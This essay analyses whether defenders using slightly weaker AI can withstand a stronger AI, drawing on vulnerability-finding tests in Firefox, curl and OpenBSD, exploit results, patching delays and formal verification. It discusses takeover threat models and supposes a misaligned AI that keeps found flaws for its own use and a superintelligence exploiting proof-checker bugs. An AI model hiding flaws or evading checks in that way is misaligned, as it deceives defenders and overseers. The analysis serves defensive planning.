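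Falling costs let more people use capable AI, even when followers don't catch up with the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a defender six months from now can buy 3.6 times as much work at today's best level for the same money. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

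Leading developers' models also get cheaper. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that on tasks both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. By December, the leading model could be the cheaper one. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives $1.01 a task for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, and $5.08 for the Chinese model GLM-5.4, which scored 42. A leader with cheaper models can run more copies of them.

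### Compute and the claim of a two-year lead

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they tightened export controls on chips and stopped large-scale distillation. It estimated the American lead at the time at several months or more. Anthropic presented this as a matter of democratic security, but it also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

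Anthropic bases its case mainly on chips. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese manufacturer Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in chips grows into a lasting advantage in AI.

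Anthropic wrote in the same essay that most past gains in ability had come from using more compute. Kaplan's figures from seven months later show better algorithms dominating, but they cover a more recent period, so the two claims are compatible. But if fairly modest training runs can match the leading models, a chip shortage is less certain to keep a competitor two years behind.

All the measured lags are under 12 months, and for much of 2026 the American lead seemed to be shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking skills had fallen from between six and ten months during most of 2025 to between four and seven. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. When Kimi K3 appeared in July,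 it was five weeks behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index by the matching rule. In October, China Daily, a state-owned newspaper with an obvious reason to publicise a small gap, put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Percentages like these make a lag look smaller than it is. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap. The leading Chinese model at the time was GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed about six months behind.

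The gap between the best Chinese model and the leading model seems to have started widening in the autumn. Huxiu reported on 8 December that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and that all of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gap had been four points in January, but the two figures can't be safely compared because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Raschka, who keeps an archive of the scores, warns against comparing versions. For example, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by one point in July and by three on the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in September, though both models had been on the market the whole time.

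Huxiu also reported that the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. A change of tests is less likely to explain this increase. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The American lead probably narrowed until the summer and widened afterwards, but one autumn isn't enough to show that it will reach a year.

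Even if the United States led other countries by two years, no single developer would be alone at the frontier, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be weeks or a few months apart. But all three are in the same country, so a single government could direct all of the leading developers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones behind them.

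### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these leads are measured between public releases, but companies finish their models before releasing them. Suppose a follower's public models are four months behind the leader's, but the leader holds back a finished model for six months and the follower for only one. The real lead is then nine months. If both hold their models back for the same time, the public figure is correct.

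The delay varies, and companies don't publish it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June the American Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. As a result, customers couldn't use the model at the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking for a time. Axios suggested that American companies might now hesitate to show their best work for fear of more intervention. Limits on release keep a strong model away from most defenders as well as from attackers and competitors.

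The size of China's lag is also uncertain. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good private models. Anthropic says these developers have begun to keep their best models closed. If so, the open-weight lag overstates how far behind they are.

There is a little evidence about the size of the hidden gap. CAISI tested Mythos Preview alongside GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Mythos Preview scored 80% on the unpublished programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of software repairs, Mythos Preview scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The model held back was somewhat better than its rival's public one. The comparison doesn't show what either company had in training at the time.

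Public rankings would be least reliable during a software-driven speedup, when they would matter most. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. As AI leads more of a company's research and development, the company has more reason to use its best model for research before selling it, and its lead could grow for months without changing the published scores.

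### Close scores and ability in a conflict

Two models with the same score can give their owners very different amounts of power. A company with 11 times as many chips can run about 11 times as many copies of an equally good model, and the outcome of a fight over computer networks would depend on the number of copies as well as their quality. Rankings leave out the number of copies because they score one model at a time.

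The general indexes also measure average performance over a fixed set of tasks. An attacker needs to be far enough ahead in only one skill, and Kimi K3 shows how far a model's skill in one field can lag behind its overall score. None of the indexes tests how well an AI deceives an opponent, wins allies or recovers when somebody is working against it.

Distillation can also give close rivals the same flaw. A model trained on a leading model's outputs would count as a close rival in every ranking, but if it has picked up the leading model's faults along with its skills, it might be a poor check on that model.

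## Tests of strong and weaker AI at finding software flaws

General rankings are a poor guide to who would win a conflict, but computer security offers a direct test of whether a slightly weaker AI can protect people from a stronger one. Defenders can search a program with the weaker AI, fix the flaws it finds and then search again with the stronger one. If the second search finds almost nothing, the stronger AI gives an attacker little advantage, but if it finds hundreds of serious flaws, an attacker with a lead of a few months could break into programs that seemed safe.

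An attacker has to find a flaw, prove it usable by showing that it gives some real control over the program, and often combine several usable flaws to get past several layers of protection. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate abilities, and explains that Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview partly because it had all three. Defenders mostly need only the ability to find flaws, because they can fix a flaw without proving that anybody could use it.

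### Claude Mythos and the models before it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which both models and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 searched the same code for flaws. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program.

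Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and a single crash at the third. Mythos caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and a handful at the third and fourth. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither earlier model did with any program.

Another test measured only whether the models could turn known flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages, and Firefox's developers had fixed them. Anthropic then tested the models on the unfixed version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

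These results count against the fourth premise of the crowded-world argument, that a small gap in ability gives only a small advantage. A model that often produced working attacks came two months after one that almost never did. But the Firefox test also provides some of the best evidence for the argument. The weaker model had found these flaws but could rarely exploit them, and Firefox's developers had removed them before Anthropic announced the stronger model. Defenders don't need an AI that can attack as well as their opponent's if their own can find the same flaws first.

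Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos to look for unknown flaws. Mythos first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. The researchers then assigned each copy of the model a different file, so that the copies would not all report the same thing, but gave no other guidance on where to look. A further copy checked each report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash a machine over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years.

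The ages of these flaws are evidence of how much human experts and older tools had missed, but somebody has to search with a weaker AI first to find out how much it would miss.

### What earlier searches left in Firefox

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, did roughly that. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla made 22 fixes after an early collaboration using Opus 4.6. It then built its own search system, tried it with Opus 4.6 and later switched to an early version of Mythos. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos found 271 more flaws, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla had told the model which files or functions to examine, but not what was wrong with them.

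The later search found twelve times as many flaws as the first, most of them serious. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the hope that the weaker model would find the flaws first, because the model was not the only thing that changed. Mozilla gives equal prominence to its own improvements in directing the models, running many at once and filtering out false reports. Its work with Opus 4.6 began as small experiments, and Mozilla did not wait for that model to stop finding flaws before moving on. The same search system running other models still produced about 37 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. A thorough search with Opus 4.6 would probably have found some of the 271, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how many.

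The ratings also overstate how many ways attackers had to break into the browser. Mozilla rates a flaw high if it causes a type of crash that attackers can sometimes exploit, generally without checking whether they could exploit that particular flaw. A single such flaw usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website's code in a separate, restricted process.

The Next Web reported that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said software defects are "finite" and defenders can "finally find them all". A few weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote more cautiously that they hadn't yet found all the flaws in Firefox. A limited number of flaws helps defenders only if they remove old ones faster than programmers add new ones.

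### Six months of searches in curl

Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, comes closer to the ideal test, because weaker AI tools had searched it for months before Mythos did. It has 176,000 lines of code, far fewer than a browser, and more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for security flaws.

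Mythos then searched the code and listed five security flaws as confirmed. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and the project's security team accepted one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He also gave a less dismissive explanation, that earlier tools had already found the easier flaws. If so, the result is what we would expect under the crowded-world argument when weaker AI searches a program thoroughly before stronger AI arrives.

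curl's June release fixed 18 flaws, a record for the project at the time, and AISLE (2026) says it found six of them, including the oldest ever reported in curl. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's tool had found nothing either. AISLE ran its own system and sent 29 reports within a day or so. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, the curl team quickly accepted six of them as low-severity flaws. AISLE sells this service and so has an interest in the comparison, but curl's maintainers decided which reports to accept.

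Three weeks later, Anthropic's own OSS Scanner, a new service that checks important open-source projects, reported a much worse flaw, which could let a hostile server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The curl team rated the flaw's severity as high, the first such rating since 2023. It was one of 22 flaws that the team fixed in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, thought an attack had only a slim chance of success because it would need so many conditions to hold at once. Ten days after the fixes were released, the team had confirmed thirteen more flaws, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

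The team confirmed more than 60 further flaws in the six months after Mythos found one. Some may have been in new code, since curl changes every day, but the record for the oldest flaw shows that others had survived every earlier search. An empty report therefore means that one model, used in one way, has stopped finding flaws. Anthropic doesn't say which model its scanner uses, so the later finds could come from a stronger model or from a better way of using the same one.

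The falling severity is more encouraging. Only one of those 60 or so flaws was rated high severity. In November the scanner reported 45 flaws at once. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed the other four. One of the dismissed reports was the opposite of the truth, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

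That 11% acceptance rate contrasts with Anthropic's own checks in the spring. Carlini and colleagues hired security experts to review 198 reports by Mythos, and the experts' severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of them. The curl team had recently raised its standard for calling something a security flaw, and curl has few serious flaws left to find. Even so, large totals announced by AI companies are hard to interpret until a program's maintainers have reviewed them.

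### Smaller models, with and without hints

Soon after the Mythos announcement, AISLE tested how much of the result needed such a strong model. It isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased, explained what the code did and asked much smaller models to assess it. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another worked out most of it.

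*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum essay, objects that AISLE gave these models the location of the code and hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos searched entire programs. Deciding where to look is a large part of the work, so AISLE's test measures whether a small model can recognise a flaw, not whether it would have found the flaw on its own.

A reader showed another weakness by giving one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, which the model still called faulty. AISLE then ran six of its models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only one model was right every time. A model that reports flaws in almost all code will always "find" the real one, but it would also send maintainers many false reports unless something else checked them. Fort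 accepts this and argues that the system around the model, which picks the code and checks the answers, matters more than the model.

AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a follow-up test without directions, in which a simple program used small models to scan whole codebases. The program repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs it had found. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an independent researcher describes reproducing the Mythos findings with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The researcher's own search software directed the models and also found previously unreported flaws.

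Both follow-ups came out after Anthropic had announced the flaws. A researcher who knows that a program contains a certain kind of serious flaw knows which program to choose, how long to keep looking and when a search system is working, even if the model gets no hints. The curl results don't have this problem, since nobody knew about those flaws beforehand. In a comment on the essay, Fort cited AISLE's success with curl as better evidence than its experiments with tiny models.

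Weaker models seem to be much closer to Mythos in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both groups of researchers leave open the possibility that Mythos was better at building working attacks. Several of AISLE's small models proposed plausible plans for exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with the solution Mythos used, and AISLE didn't test whether the plans worked.

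UK AISI's hacking tests also suggest a wider gap between open-weight and leading models on longer attacks. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines with nobody defending it. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model UK AISI had tested, got about as far as a leading model released almost seven months earlier. On short, separate hacking tasks, it was only four months behind. The institute considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of longer attacks. A full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

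Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, but an earlier competition planted a known number, so it could measure the share that AI systems found. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source programs for the planted flaws. Some tasks pointed the systems to a recent change in the code and others covered a whole program. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, or 77% of the total, up from 37% in the semi-final a year before, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 77% is out of date, but it shows that several good systems can all miss the same flaw.

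### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Long before AI could help find flaws, researchers studied how often different people found the same ones, because intelligence agencies wanted to know whether a flaw they kept secret would stay secret.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 attack programs from a private stockpile. They estimated that outsiders would discover and publish about 5.7% of the flaws that such a stockpile relied on in a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The RAND figure is probably lower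 because the flaws in a private stockpile have already escaped notice, and because the figure excludes discoveries that others kept secret.

Overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose defenders have found 80 flaws in a program, and they later learn that an attacker independently found 40, eight of which the defenders had also found. That is 20% of the attacker's flaws. If those 40 are typical of all the flaws in the program, the defenders' 80 are also about 20% of the total, which is therefore about 400. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and both sides tend to find the easy ones, so this calculation makes the defenders' search look more complete than it is.

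Judged this way, human searchers were far from finding everything. AI should raise the overlap, since it can examine every file where a person has time for only a few, and many people now use the same models. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, attributes duplicate reports to several people running the same tools. Those duplicates are a good sign for defenders only if attackers use similar tools. If defenders all rely on one model and an attacker has a different one, the defenders may find nearly all the same flaws as one another and still miss what the attacker finds. AISLE's results on curl, after Mythos had found nothing, show that a search that looks complete may cover little.

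### How complete a search has to be

Suppose a program has 50 flaws that an attacker could use, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one remains. If they have a 99.9% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the chance that at least one remains falls to 5%.

Several layers of protection help much more when each layer has few flaws left. An attack that has to pass three independent layers, each starting with 50 flaws, can succeed only if every layer still has at least one flaw. The chance of that is 79% if the defenders find 95% of flaws, and about 0.01% if they find 99.9%.

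| Chance of finding each flaw | Average number left per layer | One layer has a flaw left | All three layers have a flaw left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 92% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 39% | 6% |
| 0.9975 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01% |

Adding a second, independent search that also has a 0.95 chance of finding each flaw would raise the combined chance to 0.9975. Defenders with two different mediocre tools could therefore be much safer than defenders with one good tool. Running the same tool twice would help much less, because the second run would tend to miss the same flaws.

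A flaw that defenders miss does no harm until someone finds it, so the risk also depends on how much stronger the attacker's AI is. Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders find 95% of the flaws. An attacker whose AI is about as good as theirs might find only a fifth of the flaws they missed, and would have a 6% chance of finding a way through all three layers. A much stronger AI might find four-fifths of them, raising the chance to 66%. The safety of defenders who miss this many flaws therefore depends heavily on the attacker's AI not being much stronger than theirs. Defenders who find 99.9% of the flaws are fairly safe even from an attacker that finds all the rest.

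### Why layers may fail together

The 0.01% figure is far too low if the layers share a weakness. They may contain the same code, since a program like curl is used in a vast number of products. The same AI may also have searched all of them, so a type of flaw it can't recognise would survive in every layer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the defenders' AI has such a blind spot and that the attacker knows about it. The chance of a way through is then at least 1%, about a hundred times the figure for independent layers, and searching more carefully with the same AI won't reduce it.

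Layers of defense in real software stopped Mythos in some cases. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, and found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network. Mythos couldn't turn any of them into a successful attack because of the kernel's other protections. Mozilla's engineers saw many attempts to break out of Firefox's restricted processes fail because they had earlier removed a whole class of weakness instead of fixing individual cases.

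Elsewhere, Mythos did gain full control of Linux machines. In nearly a dozen cases, it started from an ordinary user's account and combined two, three or four flaws. Carlini and colleagues think that protections which only make an attack tedious will lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. Protections that block an action outright should hold up better. A layer that took a human attacker three weeks to get past may take an AI an afternoon, so the number of layers is a poor measure of how much protection is left.

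### The defenders' head start

Anthropic used its lead to give defenders an early start. It announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, which let a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use the model to look for flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

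A head start like this lets the partners use the stronger model to find flaws that weaker ones missed, and later attackers can't exploit any flaw that the partners fix in time. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, they would have caught up with Mythos between August and November 2026. The institute warned against assuming this, because its figures predate the unusually large jump that Mythos made. Either way, the value of the head start depends on how much the partners can fix in that time, and when Anthropic announced the project, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found.

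Access to Mythos was also uneven. Stenberg signed a contract to use it on curl, waited for weeks, and eventually received a report from someone else who had access. Curl is one of the most widely used programs in the world, so smaller projects probably did no better.

Early access depends on the leading developer being willing to share and on the model being trustworthy. A misaligned AI asked to search for flaws could report most of them and keep a few for its own use. Defenders who suspected this would have to check its work with an older model or a rival company's, a situation similar to the tests on Firefox and curl. Having several developers near the front would also help here, because their models are less likely to omit the same flaws.

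Defenders also have the source code. This is a smaller advantage than it used to be, because Mythos could reconstruct readable code from finished programs and found flaws in browsers and operating systems whose source is secret. For open-source software, attackers can read the same code. Developers have a more durable advantage in being able to search each change for flaws before anyone installs it. AISLE's system already checks proposed changes to curl and to the encryption library OpenSSL, and Mozilla plans to do the same for Firefox. If defenders catch a flaw at that stage, no attacker can use it, however strong its AI. This advantage doesn't extend to flaws in older code, which attackers may exploit before defenders find and fix them.

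The costs favour the attacker. Stenberg's slides quote the company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings in a program with 1.8 million lines of code. Reviewing the findings would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, if each took an engineer half an hour. A developer who wants to be safe has to go through nearly all of them, while an attacker can try the most promising ones and stop at the first that works.

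Attackers can also choose a less carefully tested program. Curl and Firefox have skilled, attentive maintainers, and experts had tested both for years before AI arrived. Stenberg expects any project that hasn't yet used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws when it does. An AI seeking money or a place to run copies of itself would need only a few such neglected targets. To take lasting control of the world, it would also have to break into well-defended targets and keep its access after its first victims noticed.

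## How quickly defences have been put in place

Finding a flaw in a program protects a machine only once the corrected version is running on it. Someone has to check the report, write a fix and release it, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install it. Hardening time includes all of these steps, and in 2026 AI sped up the search for flaws far more than the other steps.

### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

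By mid-November 2026, public databases listed more than 100,000 new software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws, so defenders who can identify that group can deal with it first.

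Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software shows where repairs are delayed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 were waiting with the programs' maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In the eight weeks since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

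The true number of fixes is higher. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including those whose maintainers never replied to the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found with Anthropic's models and fixed in their own products. This omission could be large, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. But the record for open-source software is poor even on the higher count, because 629 is less than 3% of the 23,019 findings Anthropic already had when it opened the ledger in May.

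Much of the delay comes from people checking reports. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by scanning open-source software and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, which left the checking to them. Maintainers can't rely on the model's own ratings to decide what to fix first. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, confirming every flaw and attaching evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

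Repairs also go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw owns the software, because it doesn't need anyone else's time or agreement to fix it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a published program, so this total isn't directly comparable with a count of such flaws.

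Installing the fix takes even longer. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the figures may have changed since.

Attackers are often quicker. The security company Rapid7 found in its report on the third quarter of 2026 that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. This seems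 to contradict Rapid7's finding, but the catalogue spans many years, and officials may confirm an attack long after it began.

Heaton's data also give a rough idea of how long some equipment goes without updates. For a quarter of the flaws, the gap was more than 1,403 days, or nearly four years. Attackers would have little use for a flaw that old if almost everyone had installed the fix. American rules for the high-voltage grid allow operators 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk some other way. A plan may be sensible when installing the patch means shutting down part of a power station, but it can leave the flaw in place for years.

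Owners who can do without remote access can protect a machine without a patch by disconnecting it from the internet, which takes much less time than replacing it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, after a cyber-attack, the number of Danfoss industrial controllers in France that outsiders could reach over the internet had fallen by 71%.

Anthropic is trying to shorten the earlier stages. From January 2027 it will give developers 30 days, instead of 90, to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before making it public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that AI can now help write fixes, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company accepts that developers can't always fix some flaws that fast, including those in critical infrastructure, and will agree a separate schedule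 for them.

If a developer takes the full 30 days to fix a reported flaw and the median organisation takes another 87 to install the fix, the whole process takes nearly four months. According to UK AISI's figures, open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking skill by four to seven months. The median organisation could therefore just about keep up with attackers who use open-weight models, provided someone found and checked the flaw as soon as the leading model appeared, but half of organisations take longer to install fixes.

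AI can shorten only part of the time a repair takes. Suppose a repair takes 150 days, with 30 for finding and checking the flaw, 30 for writing and testing the fix, and 90 for installing it. If AI does the first two parts ten times faster, the total falls to 96 days. If AI's ability grew sixfold a year, attackers' AI would become about twice as capable during the original 150 days. If AI research also ran ten times faster, it would become about 110 times as capable during the shorter 96 days.

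### Proving that a program can't crash

*Formal verification* can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. An engineer or an AI writes a precise statement of what a program must never do, then a mathematical proof that the program never does it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this suits AI unusually well, because the checker rejects any incorrect proof and makes the model try again.

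Formal verification used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

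In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source code libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The work started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many partly random inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that they held for every permitted input, including those never tested. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

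The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data into a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, each test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds for a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, which is much less common than the Intel-style and Arm chips in most computers and phones. The proofs don't cover a library's other entry points or programs that run several threads at once. They also don't rule out a program leaking a password or accepting a forged signature without crashing.

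Other teams have extended the method to common chips and to other kinds of security. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of how a complete Linux program behaves on x86, the Intel-style chip design. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal on Arm chips. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust.

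Those 26,000 lines matter because a checker can't test whether a statement describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement and the right model of the machine. The forum writer Thane Ruthenis raised a more serious worry, that a misaligned superintelligence could design tools to exploit bugs in the checker or people's misunderstandings of what it had proved. Kleppmann's answer to the worry about bugs is that the checker is small and itself verified. The worry about misunderstandings is harder to answer, and it gives people a reason to write or at least review the definitions themselves.

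Proofs support the crowded-world argument in a way that searches can't, because a stronger AI may find flaws that a weaker one missed, but it can't find a crash that a correct proof has ruled out, however much stronger it is. A proof protects users only after they install the verified version, so *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs with concrete plans for adoption. The main proof of seL4 dates from 2009, but most computers still run unverified operating systems.

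It takes less effort to remove code that outsiders can reach but users don't need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that used Claude for this in 25 open-source programs. AI can quickly suggest what to remove, but maintainers still have to decide which features their users can do without.

### Defences that need factories, buildings or agreement

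Outside software, using AI to design a defence faster can do little to shorten the total wait. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. An instant design would have shortened the wait by about 1%. Most of the time went on trials and building up production. By the start of 2022, about half the world's people were fully vaccinated, but only around one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. AI might choose better candidates and analyse results sooner, but researchers would still have to wait for side effects to appear and for some participants to be exposed to the virus.

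Better indoor air would help against diseases not yet identified, and Buterin relies on it in his case against a biological takeover. Filters and germ-killing lamps already exist, but ASHRAE, the American society that sets ventilation standards, didn't publish its first standard for controlling airborne infection until July 2023, more than three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The standard is voluntary unless a building code adopts it, and owners still have to buy and fit the equipment.

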